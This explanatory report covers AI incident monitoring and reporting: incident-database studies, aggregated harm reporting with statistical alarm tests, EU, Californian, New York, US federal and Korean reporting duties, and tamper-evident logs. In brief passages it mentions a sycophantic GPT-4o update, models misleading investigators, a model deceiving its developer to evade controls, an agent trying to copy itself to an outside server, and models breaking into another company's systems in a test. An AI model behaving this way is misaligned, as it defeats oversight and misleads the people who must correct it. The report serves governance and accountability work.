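*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used the AIID to look for evidence that organisations monitor their systems. The researchers started with 1,365 records and kept incidents from 2020 to 2026. A keyword search and manual review left 1,123 relevant to governance after release. They then removed cases of deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and similar matters, which left 480.

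Software searched the news reports and database fields for words that suggested monitoring, notification, recall and so on. It used them to rate each incident against the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and a voluntary US framework. For 77.1 per cent of the incidents it found no evidence of post-market monitoring, which the AI Act requires of developers of high-risk systems. The ratings for this duty differed enormously depending on who had detected the problem:

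| Who detected the problem | Incidents | Rated fully or partly compliant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own monitoring | 24 | 21 | 87.5% |
| Outsiders, such as journalists or users | 456 | 24 | 5.3% |

The researchers call internal monitoring a strong indicator of compliance and "plausibly a direct contributor to it". But their compliance rating partly depended on how each problem came to light. If an organisation found a problem itself, that counted as evidence that it was monitoring the system. Internally detected incidents would therefore score better even if monitoring had no other benefit. The researchers' statistical test rules out chance as the explanation, but not this overlap.

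There were only 24 internal cases, so reclassifying three would change the rate by 12.5 percentage points. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the organisations involved may also have been better run in general.

The 77.1 per cent figure is also a poor measure of how many organisations broke the law. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe the developer's monitoring programme, so leaving it out of the article doesn't prove that the developer had none. Mumtaz and colleagues accept that missing evidence is different from a breach, but they still label these incidents non-compliant.

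Many of the incidents also fell outside the AI Act. The EU adopted it only in June 2024, more than four years after the study period began, its monitoring duty covers only high-risk systems, and the AIID includes incidents from all over the world. The researchers treated the GDPR as applying to 219 incidents but calculated the monitoring figures for all 480.

Outsiders detected 95 per cent of the incidents, but this figure too depends on which incidents get into the news. A company that finds and fixes a fault early usually has no reason to announce it. If companies had found another 1,000 problems of the same kind without announcing them, outsiders would have detected only 31 per cent of the total. The study still shows that when an AI failure becomes public, somebody outside the organisation has usually detected it, which is a good reason to make reporting easier for outsiders.

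### What vaccine reporting does differently

The United States has collected reports of suspected vaccine side effects for decades through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies run. Patients can submit reports, while manufacturers and health workers must report certain events. Each report includes the vaccine, the suspected side effect, and details such as the patient's age and sex.

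The agencies also have separate figures on how many people have had each vaccine, and check whether any side effect appears unusually often. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination may be a coincidence, but a cluster of reports leads to further research and, if necessary, a warning or a change in the guidelines.

A complaints system without this kind of analysis achieves less. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks to the bank concerned, which must respond. This can help the customer, but in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) say they know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the complaints, even though academic researchers found worrying patterns in the same data.

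### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji, Benjamin Recht and Irene Chen propose systems like VAERS for AI, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by one AI system describe their own experiences with it. An administrator decides beforehand what pattern of reports will lead to action, then combines the reports as they arrive. The AIID instead collects news events about any AI system.

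People can report harm from a system they don't use themselves. Relatives of a ChatGPT user could report that it was feeding his delusions, and patients could report mistakes by software that writes up their medical appointments. The developer can run the reporting system, or it can be run by an organisation that uses the AI or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer can fix a fault quickly, but can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. A charity can publish them, but it can't change the AI system and may run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension for checking Uber's payments to its drivers, no longer exists.

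When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, so many users posted its absurd or alarming answers on Twitter that OpenAI could hardly miss the pattern. Likes and reposts in effect combined the reports. But a fault that affects a few hundred people and isn't funny probably won't spread this way, so a formal system for collecting reports would help.

Two earlier projects came close to what Dai and colleagues propose. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos that they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate number of these videos, and people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. The other project, FairFare, collected drivers' pay records from ride-hailing apps, and its statistics helped bring about new legislation.

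### From reports to rates of harm

A group may file more reports because it suffers more harm, or because its members are readier to complain. Suppose an AI system has 10,000 users, of whom 2,000 (20 per cent) are over 65. The administrator receives 200 reports of harm, each from a different person, and 70 of them (35 per cent) come from this group:

| | Over 65 | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 | 8,000 |
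| Reports | 70 | 130 |
| Reports per 100 users | 3.5 | 1.625 |

The over-65s report 3.5 / 1.625 ≈ 2.15 times as often as the others. Suppose that they are at most 1.5 times as ready to report a harm when they suffer one. Readiness can then explain only part of the difference, and they must suffer harm at least

2.15 / 1.5 ≈ 1.4

times as often. For example, if they report 30 per cent of harms and the others report 20 per cent, the 70 reports stand for about 233 harms and the 130 for 650. That is 11.7 harms per 100 older users and 8.1 per 100 others.

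The conclusion depends on the figure of 1.5. If older people were 2.15 times as likely to report a harm they had suffered, that alone would explain the whole difference. The administrator cannot get the right figure from the reports and has to estimate it, perhaps by surveying a random sample of users about harms they did and did not report.

The calculation also needs a reference population, meaning everyone who could have suffered the harm and reported it. For a bank's lending model that is everyone who applied, and for a vaccine it is everyone who received it. If the administrator compared the reports with the whole country's population instead, a group could look badly treated just because it used the system more. A charity that wanted to collect reports about ChatGPT would have trouble defining the reference population, because it doesn't know who the users are.

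### When to raise an alarm

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a test that an administrator can update after every report. The test compares each group with the average for the whole population, including that group. In the example, the over-65s' share of reports is 1.75 times their share of users (35 / 20). If their ratio of reports to harms is at most 1.25 times the average, they suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average user (1.75 / 1.25).

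Suppose the administrator wants an alarm if a group suffers harm more than 1.2 times as often as average. The share of reports that it should tolerate from the over-65s is

0.20 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 0.30.

One version is a betting test like those for error rates and fairness gaps. After each report, it multiplies the play money by

1 + λ × (x − 0.30),

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the stake. With a stake of 0.24, a report from an older user multiplies the money by 1.168 and any other report multiplies it by 0.928. The alarm again goes off at 20, which keeps the chance of a false one to 5 per cent. If older users file 35 per cent of reports, it comes after roughly 520 reports. A tolerated share of 25 per cent and a suitable stake would reduce that to about 120.

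As in the fairness test, the method adjusts the stake as it goes. Testing 29 groups at once would require the money to reach 580 instead of 20, which roughly doubles the wait.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared 29 groups by age and sex, using vaccination figures for the reference population. They set the betting test to flag any group that filed more than twice its expected share of reports. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Published studies later confirmed that young men were most at risk.

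The result suggests that once doctors suspected a problem, the test could have quickly shown who was most at risk. It doesn't show that the test would have detected the link to myocarditis by itself, because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

A second trial used real mortgage decisions by three large US lenders and simulated reports from people they had refused. It defined harm as a lender refusing somebody whose debts were low for their income, and it divided people into 115 groups by age, sex and race. When people with healthy finances were the most likely to report, the betting test needed 638 reports on average to identify the first group, which suffered the harm 1.7 times as often as average. Raising the tolerated ratio of reports from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average number of reports needed to more than 16,000.

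The researchers also tried a pattern in which people with the worst finances complained most. The betting test still identified groups with much more harm than average. At one setting, a quicker test, whose guarantee is only approximate, identified groups that suffered the harm only 1.05 times as often as average, so its alarms would mostly have wasted investigators' time.

### False, strategic and duplicate reports

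Anyone can file a false report, and some people have a reason to. A competitor or a political campaign could flood the system, as people sometimes do with online reviews. The 2025 paper shows how much false reports matter. If a group reports k times as often as the average user, the share of its members who suffered harm is

(k − f) / (t − f),

where t is how often harmed members report and f is how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate. With k = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, half of the group has suffered harm. If f is 1.5, the answer is zero, and false reports explain everything.

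The best way to deal with false reports is to check a sample. Suppose the administrator has 1,000 reports, 350 of them from people over 65, and investigates a random 100 from that group and 100 from everyone else. If 40 of the first 100 and 10 of the second are false, about 210 genuine reports remain from older users and 585 from the others. Older users then file genuine reports only 1.44 times as often as other users. If they may be up to 1.5 times as likely to report a harm, that difference no longer proves that they suffer more harm.

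The two kinds of system need to treat duplicates differently. In the AIID, each event should have one record, however many newspapers cover it. In aggregated reporting, 300 people who received the same dangerous advice should count as 300 harms, but one person who reports the same harm three times should count once. Requiring an account would prevent most repeat reports, but it would discourage people who want to stay anonymous.

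Publicity is harder to deal with. A news story about bias against one group may prompt hundreds of its members to report within days. Their reports may all be true, but the old estimate of the group's readiness to report no longer holds. The administrator can separately analyse the reports made before the story.

Unreported harm is a more serious problem. People may not know that the reporting system exists, may find the form too difficult or may not realise that AI was involved. Suppose the over-65s suffer harm 1.4 times as often as others but are only half as likely to report it. They would then file about 15 per cent of the reports although they make up 20 per cent of users, and the test would never raise an alarm. A lack of reports should therefore never count as evidence that an AI system is safe. Surveys and direct checks of outcomes can find harm in groups that rarely complain.

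Dai and her co-authors accept that reports can be noisy and that too few people may send them. They argue in their 2026 paper that people's behavior depends partly on the system's design, and that nobody will learn how people behave without building one. To their knowledge, no AI system in mainstream use has such a reporting system. This is a fair argument for trials, but an administrator should not publish accusations until it has tested its assumptions about who reports.

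### Reporting beyond the largest developers

New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents. It identifies these models by the money and computing power used to train them. In October 2026, J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University published a memo arguing that this scope is too narrow. They summarise it in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

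Matias and Zhang mainly object that the computing power used in training doesn't determine what an AI agent can do. A small model with access to a company's bank account can cause more damage than a large one that only answers questions. They would consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They mention University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

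Developers of open-weight models often can't see what happens after somebody downloads them, so the memo calls for everyone in the supply chain to report incidents. For example, if a shop's bookkeeping agent pays a fraudster, the shop and its bank will know long before the model's developer does.

The memo also warns that models trained by trial and error have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this. The first claim is too sweeping to apply to every such model, but an investigator still should not rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

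Matias and Zhang want common standards for incident reports and their analysis, because otherwise reports from different companies cannot be compared. They also expect some companies to avoid reporting, since a report can bring unwelcome attention. They propose making reporting cheaper and having strong rules on conflicts of interest. Cheaper reporting would help a small business more than a large developer with something to hide, for which the cost of filling in a form hardly matters.

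Wider reporting would also bring in many more trivial and mistaken reports, which somebody would have to read. The state could start with agents that can make payments, control equipment or give medical advice, and ask for only a few facts at first.

The RAISE Act gives the public a way to report critical safety incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But the Act covers only a handful of developers and limits reportable incidents to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, as Mengesha and colleagues describe. A tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's screening software would have to complain elsewhere.

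## Legal duties to monitor and report

Most of the monitoring described so far is voluntary. The EU, California, New York and South Korea have passed laws that make some of it compulsory, and the US government has set rules for its own agencies. The laws differ in whom they cover and in how serious a harm must be before anyone has to report it. In nearly every case, the company is the first to judge whether a harm is serious enough to report.

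### Monitoring high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, lending, education and policing. Annex I covers AI in products that the EU already regulates for safety, such as medical devices.

Article 72 requires the developer of a high-risk system to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. The developer must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so it cannot just wait for complaints. It must use the data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must be based on a written plan, which forms part of the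 system's technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 72*.

The article does not specify how often to measure, how large a fall in accuracy should prompt a review, or whether to follow up people the system turned down. It also gives the developer no right to demand data from customers, who usually know more about outcomes.

Deployers have their own duties under Article 26, including monitoring the system according to the developer's instructions and passing on relevant information. If a deployer has reason to think normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and promptly tell the developer or distributor and the national authority. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the developer first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. It must also keep any of the system's automatic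 logs it controls for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law.

### What the 2026 changes postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments left the basic duty in Article 72 alone but changed when it matters and how much help developers get with it. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out the new dates for high-risk systems:

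| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Model for monitoring plans | 2 February 2026, as a binding template | 2 September 2027, as guidance with a voluntary template |
| Requirements for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The guidance is due only three months before the first group of developers must comply. A developer that waits for it will have little time to agree with its customers on what data they will share.

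The most natural reading is that nobody yet has to file a report about a hiring system under Article 73. There is some confusion about whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply, because the Omnibus postponed the main parts of the Act's Chapter III, but these two articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore gives 2 August 2026 as their start date for AI in regulated products. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in Chapter III, and the amended Article 111(2) exempts systems that are on the market before Chapter III applies, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

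The exemption could matter more than the delay. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a developer that has lawfully sold or put into service a single unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. This gives developers a reason to launch before December 2027 and, after that, a reason not to redesign a system they know to be flawed, since a significant redesign would make all the duties apply.

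Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. If, in 2021, an EU welfare office had started using a high-risk model like the one at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, the Act could leave the model unmonitored for nine years.

### When a developer must report

Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

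- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination at work
- serious harm to property or the environment

The developer must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. It falls to 10 days for a death, and to two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people in several member states. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows a developer that lacks some of the facts to send an incomplete report first.

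The developer must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately.

Some developers have to report less under the AI Act. If a sepsis model sold as a medical device contributes to a death, Article 73 does not require the developer to report it, because medical device law has its own reporting rules. The Act requires the developer to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to developers of systems for sensitive uses if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them.

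The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined, and that companies have complained this makes it hard to build a reporting process. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also questions how anyone could apply the threshold uniformly. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, and published a draft and a reporting form for consultation that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

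### Following a hiring system through the rules

Suppose a Dutch company launches a new system for ranking job applicants in January 2028, after the duties have taken effect, and a Belgian supermarket chain uses it. The steps below lead from the first warning sign to a report. Italics mark each decision that can prevent the problem from being reported outside the two companies.

1. On 3 March, a recruiter notices that few people over 50 reach the shortlist. The supermarket has to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, which may not mention age. *The supermarket decides whether the recruiter's observation is relevant enough to pass on.*
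2. The supermarket tells the developer. If it thinks the system may be endangering applicants' rights, it must also stop using it and tell the Belgian authority. *The supermarket decides whether it has reason to think so.*
3. The developer can compare results by age, but Article 72 does not explicitly require that comparison. *The developer decides whether its monitoring plan calls for one.* It runs the numbers and finishes on 2 April. The system shortlisted 180 of 2,000 applicants over 50 (9 per cent) and 1,500 of 10,000 younger ones (15 per cent).
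4. The gap is far too large to be chance, but EU law allows some differences in treatment by age if an employer can justify them. *The developer decides whether the gap amounts to a breach of the law.*
5. The supermarket's own staff also influenced the results, for example by choosing which qualifications the system should favour. *The developer decides whether its system is reasonably likely to have caused the breach.*
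6. On 5 May, the developer's lawyers conclude that there has been a serious incident. *The developer decides when it became aware of it.* If the 15 days run from the lawyers' conclusion, the report is due on 20 May. If they run from the analysis, it was due on 17 April, and if they run from the recruiter's observation, on 18 March.
7. The developer reports to the Belgian authority, which must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

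If the developer's other customers have the same problem in several countries, it may be a widespread infringement, which shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to two. The developer has to check the other customers' results to learn this, so the shortest deadline applies to the kind of harm that takes the most work to recognise.

The companies can stop at any of the first five decisions without lying to anyone. If the developer concludes at step 4 that the gap is justified, it can quietly retrain the model and close the matter. That conclusion may be right, but no outsider will have checked the reasoning.

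The rules offer some protection against this. The supermarket must also inform the authority, so both companies would have to misjudge the case for it to go unreported. However, both could face discrimination claims if they admitted a breach. Rejected applicants can complain to the authority, and the supermarket must tell them that it uses the system. But Article 73 does not require anyone to tell applicants about the 9 and 15 per cent figures.

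The test in Article 73 would be easier to apply if it relied on a measurement. For example, the law could require a report whenever one group's selection rate stays below four-fifths of another's for a month. US regulators already use that ratio as a warning sign. Some of the reported gaps would turn out to be lawful, but the authority would decide which ones, and a company could no longer avoid reporting by interpreting the law in its own favour.

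### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. The article sets no limit in days. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply, does:

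| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Systemic-risk models (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

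Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the deadline for first reporting an incident runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer could delay that deadline by not looking for incidents, so the Code also requires it to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. The developer must tell users and other companies how to report an incident to it or to the authorities. Until an incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

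The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. An analysis of the root cause can follow, along with any related patterns from monitoring, including data on near misses. The developer must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

A near miss does not by itself trigger an incident report, but it can require the developer to update its model report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer has to do this only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the near miss has materially undermined that explanation. Suppose an agent tries to copy itself to an outside server and fails because of a wrong password. Developers could judge this event differently, and one that concluded it had merely been lucky would have to tell the AI Office, while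 one that concluded its safeguards had worked would not.

The Code also requires updates at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. The public sees much less, because developers need to publish summaries of their model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require them to publish incident reports.

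### Who is responsible inside the company

Article 72 leaves it to the developer to choose who does the monitoring. The Code is more specific. It divides the responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, and a large developer can show that it complies by assigning them like this:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
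| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run them, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance that the process works | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

The third row is the most important for monitoring. An executive responsible for launching a product has a reason to play down warnings about it, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The Code gives someone else at the top of the company the job of taking such warnings seriously. The separation is incomplete, because the product executive still manages the response to serious incidents and both may answer to the same chief executive.

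Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. They must not retaliate against employees who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if the employees reasonably believe the information is true. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study for the European Commission, found that the division of responsibilities needed clarification more than any other part of this commitment, and offers developers a checklist.

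### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act cover "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose models. SB 53 defines them as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The law does not prescribe how to monitor a model after release.

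SB 53 counts four things as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

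A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

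SB 53's reporting thresholds are much higher than the EU's. If one person died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, the Code would require the developer to report within 10 days if it thought the model was reasonably likely to have contributed. SB 53 would not normally require a report, because the harm is far below the catastrophic level and the developer has not lost control of the model. If thieves stole a model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, a developer that had signed the Code would have five days to tell the AI Office, while SB 53 would not require an incident report.

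California is ahead in requiring developers to report certain deceptive behaviour by a model, the fourth kind of incident, even if it has caused no harm. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through freedom of information requests, but from 2027 the state will publish anonymised annual summaries.

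New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments aligned several definitions with California's. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls this limit one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

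A three-day reporting limit may allow later reports than a 15-day limit if it starts later. Suppose a developer sees the first signs of an incident on 1 June but determines that an incident occurred only when it finishes investigating on 25 June. Under the three-day limit, its report is due on 28 June. A 15-day limit that ran from the first signs would have expired on 16 June. Regulators therefore need to define the start of the reporting period as carefully as its length.

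An incident report in New York must give the date of the incident, a plain description and the reasons it qualifies, and state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write its own rules, so some details may change. It can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A developer might then be able to file one report instead of two.

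### US federal agencies and South Korea

The US government's rules for its own use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards, including continued monitoring through testing and periodic human review to detect harmful effects and changes in the system, its data or how people use it.

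An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum safeguards, but its chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if meeting it would increase risks to safety overall. The agency has to report waivers to OMB and publish a summary of them. The memorandum sets no deadline for telling anyone outside the agency about a particular failure, so a benefits office could detect and correct a fault without telling the people affected, and still comply.

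South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of all this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act imposes separate duties for high-impact uses such as hiring and lending, including risk management and human supervision. It sets no deadline in days for reporting an individual incident.

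### How the rules compare

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: systemic-risk models | California | New York | US federal agencies | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must monitor | Developers and deployers | Developers | Large developers, under their own framework | Large developers, under their own framework | Agencies that use high-impact AI | Companies above a computing threshold |
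| What triggers a report | Death, serious harm, breach of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Waiver of a safeguard | No single event; companies submit results |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | None for incidents | None in the Act for incidents |
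| Recipient | National authority | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | OMB | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| What becomes public | No incident reports | Some summaries of model reports | Frameworks, model reports, annual summaries of incidents | Frameworks and model reports | List of AI uses, summaries of waivers | No incident reports |
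| Does internal use count? | Doubtful | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| Do near misses count? | No | Only through model reports | Only some deception | No separate duty | No report required | No separate duty |

Internal use is doubtful in the first column because Article 73 refers to systems "placed on the Union market". A large employer that builds a hiring system only for itself may therefore have no duty to report under that article. The Code covers a model's entire lifecycle, but it is less clear whether it applies if the developer never releases the model in the EU. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the July 2026 incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, but that similar incidents may not have to be reported in future.

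The EU's high-risk rules are the only ones in the table that set a fixed deadline by which a private company must notify a regulator of discrimination in hiring or lending. They have hardly begun to apply.

### Arguments for and against lighter rules

The EU's main reason for the delay is that the technical standards that developers were supposed to follow were late, as were many of the national authorities. According to the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this is why compliance cost more than expected. A company that has to guess what the law requires may build an expensive monitoring system and then have to replace it, which large developers can afford more easily than small ones.

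The reason given in the law for dropping the binding template is that developers can then adapt monitoring to their own organisation. This is partly reasonable, because a maker of surgical software needs to measure different things from a company that ranks job applicants, and a compulsory form can encourage staff to fill in boxes instead of looking for problems.

Overlapping reporting duties also create extra work. Since 11 September 2026, another EU law has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report serious security incidents and actively exploited weaknesses, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. An attack on a high-risk system could require reports under both laws, with different forms and deadlines, while the same engineers are trying to stop it. The Omnibus reduces some of this overlap. For example, it moves AI in machinery largely under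 the machinery rules and requires the Commission to add equivalent monitoring and reporting duties to those rules by August 2028.

But the argument about standards is much stronger for design requirements than for reporting. A developer may need a standard to know how robust a system has to be, but not to tell a regulator that somebody has died or that its system shortlists older applicants far less often than younger ones. The EU could have postponed the technical requirements and still asked for short reports of the most serious harms from August 2026. Authorities would then have had 16 months of evidence about hiring, lending and similar uses before the full rules began, and could have used it to write better guidance.

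A voluntary template also makes results harder to compare. If one developer reports errors separately for each age group and another reports only overall accuracy, a regulator cannot tell which developer's hiring system treats older applicants worse. A template with a few compulsory measures, which developers could add to, would have made comparison easier and kept most of the flexibility.

Companies dislike vague reporting thresholds because they cannot tell what to report, and critics dislike them because a company can use the doubt as a reason to stay silent. Clearer thresholds would probably reduce unnecessary costs more than another delay would, because companies would need fewer lawyers to decide whether to report.

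Critics also object that the authorities depend on what companies tell them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 about the rules for the most advanced models. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check these, including claims about computing power and test results. Incident reporting has the same weakness, since an authority that receives no reports cannot tell whether there were no incidents or companies failed to report them.

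## Records and independent investigation

When a company reports an incident, the regulator at first has only the company's account. Anyone who wants to check that account needs records from the time of the event, and either permission or a legal right to read them.

### What the records have to show

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent sends £4,500 to a fraudster. The shop blames the model, the developer blames the shop's instructions, and the bank points out that a member of staff approved the payment. To settle the matter, an investigator would need these records:

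| Question | Record | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran? | The exact version, its settings and the safeguards switched on | The developer may have changed the model since, so a new test proves little |
| What did it receive? | The request, the shop's standing instructions, and every document or web page the agent read | Nobody can tell whether a forged invoice misled the agent |
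| What did it produce? | Its answers and any written reasoning | Staff have to rely on memory |
| What did it do? | Each action, with the time and the other system's response | Nobody can check whether the agent really compared the account numbers |
| Who approved it? | The person, the time and what was on the screen | An informed approval looks the same as a careless click |

The bank's confirmation is better evidence than the agent's own log, because neither the shop nor the agent wrote it. The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence, since a model can leave out or misstate what led to an action. The records should also cover earlier approvals, so that if a manager raised the limit for unreviewed payments the week before, the investigator can see who did it and why.

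How long an organisation should keep these records depends on how long the harm takes to appear. The six-month minimum that EU law sets for deployers' logs is long enough for a stolen payment, which the bank will probably notice within days. It is far too short for a loan that fails after two years or a tumour that a scan missed three years ago. Full records take up a lot of space, so an organisation could delete most of the text after six months and keep the model version, the decision and the approval for much longer. Once an incident comes to light, the organisation should stop deleting any related records, because automatic deletion can destroy the evidence while lawyers are still discussing whether to report the incident.

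### Making later edits visible

Someone who is about to be blamed has a reason to edit the log. Software can make such edits visible by giving each entry a fingerprint, like the ones that identify known abuse images, and calculating it from both the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the rule for calculating it. Real systems use complicated rules. For a simple example, take a log of three payments and this rule: multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the payment, and keep the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so it starts from 0. The second fingerprint is then 31 × 120 + 450 = 4,170, which gives 170.

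| Entry | Original payment | Fingerprint | Edited payment | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 | 120 | £120 | 120 |
| 2 | £450 | 170 | £45 | 765 |
| 3 | £80 | 350 | £80 | 795 |

If a bookkeeper changes £450 to £45 but doesn't change the fingerprints, anyone who repeats the calculation will find an error at entry 2. If the bookkeeper also recalculates the later fingerprints, the log will look consistent again. But if the shop had already sent the last fingerprint, 350, to an outside auditor, the auditor could detect the edit because the log's last fingerprint would now be 795. The auditor would need only the last fingerprint to do this and wouldn't have to see the payments.

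The simple rule is easy to cheat, because a payment of £1,450 also gives 170. Real systems use rules for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same fingerprint.

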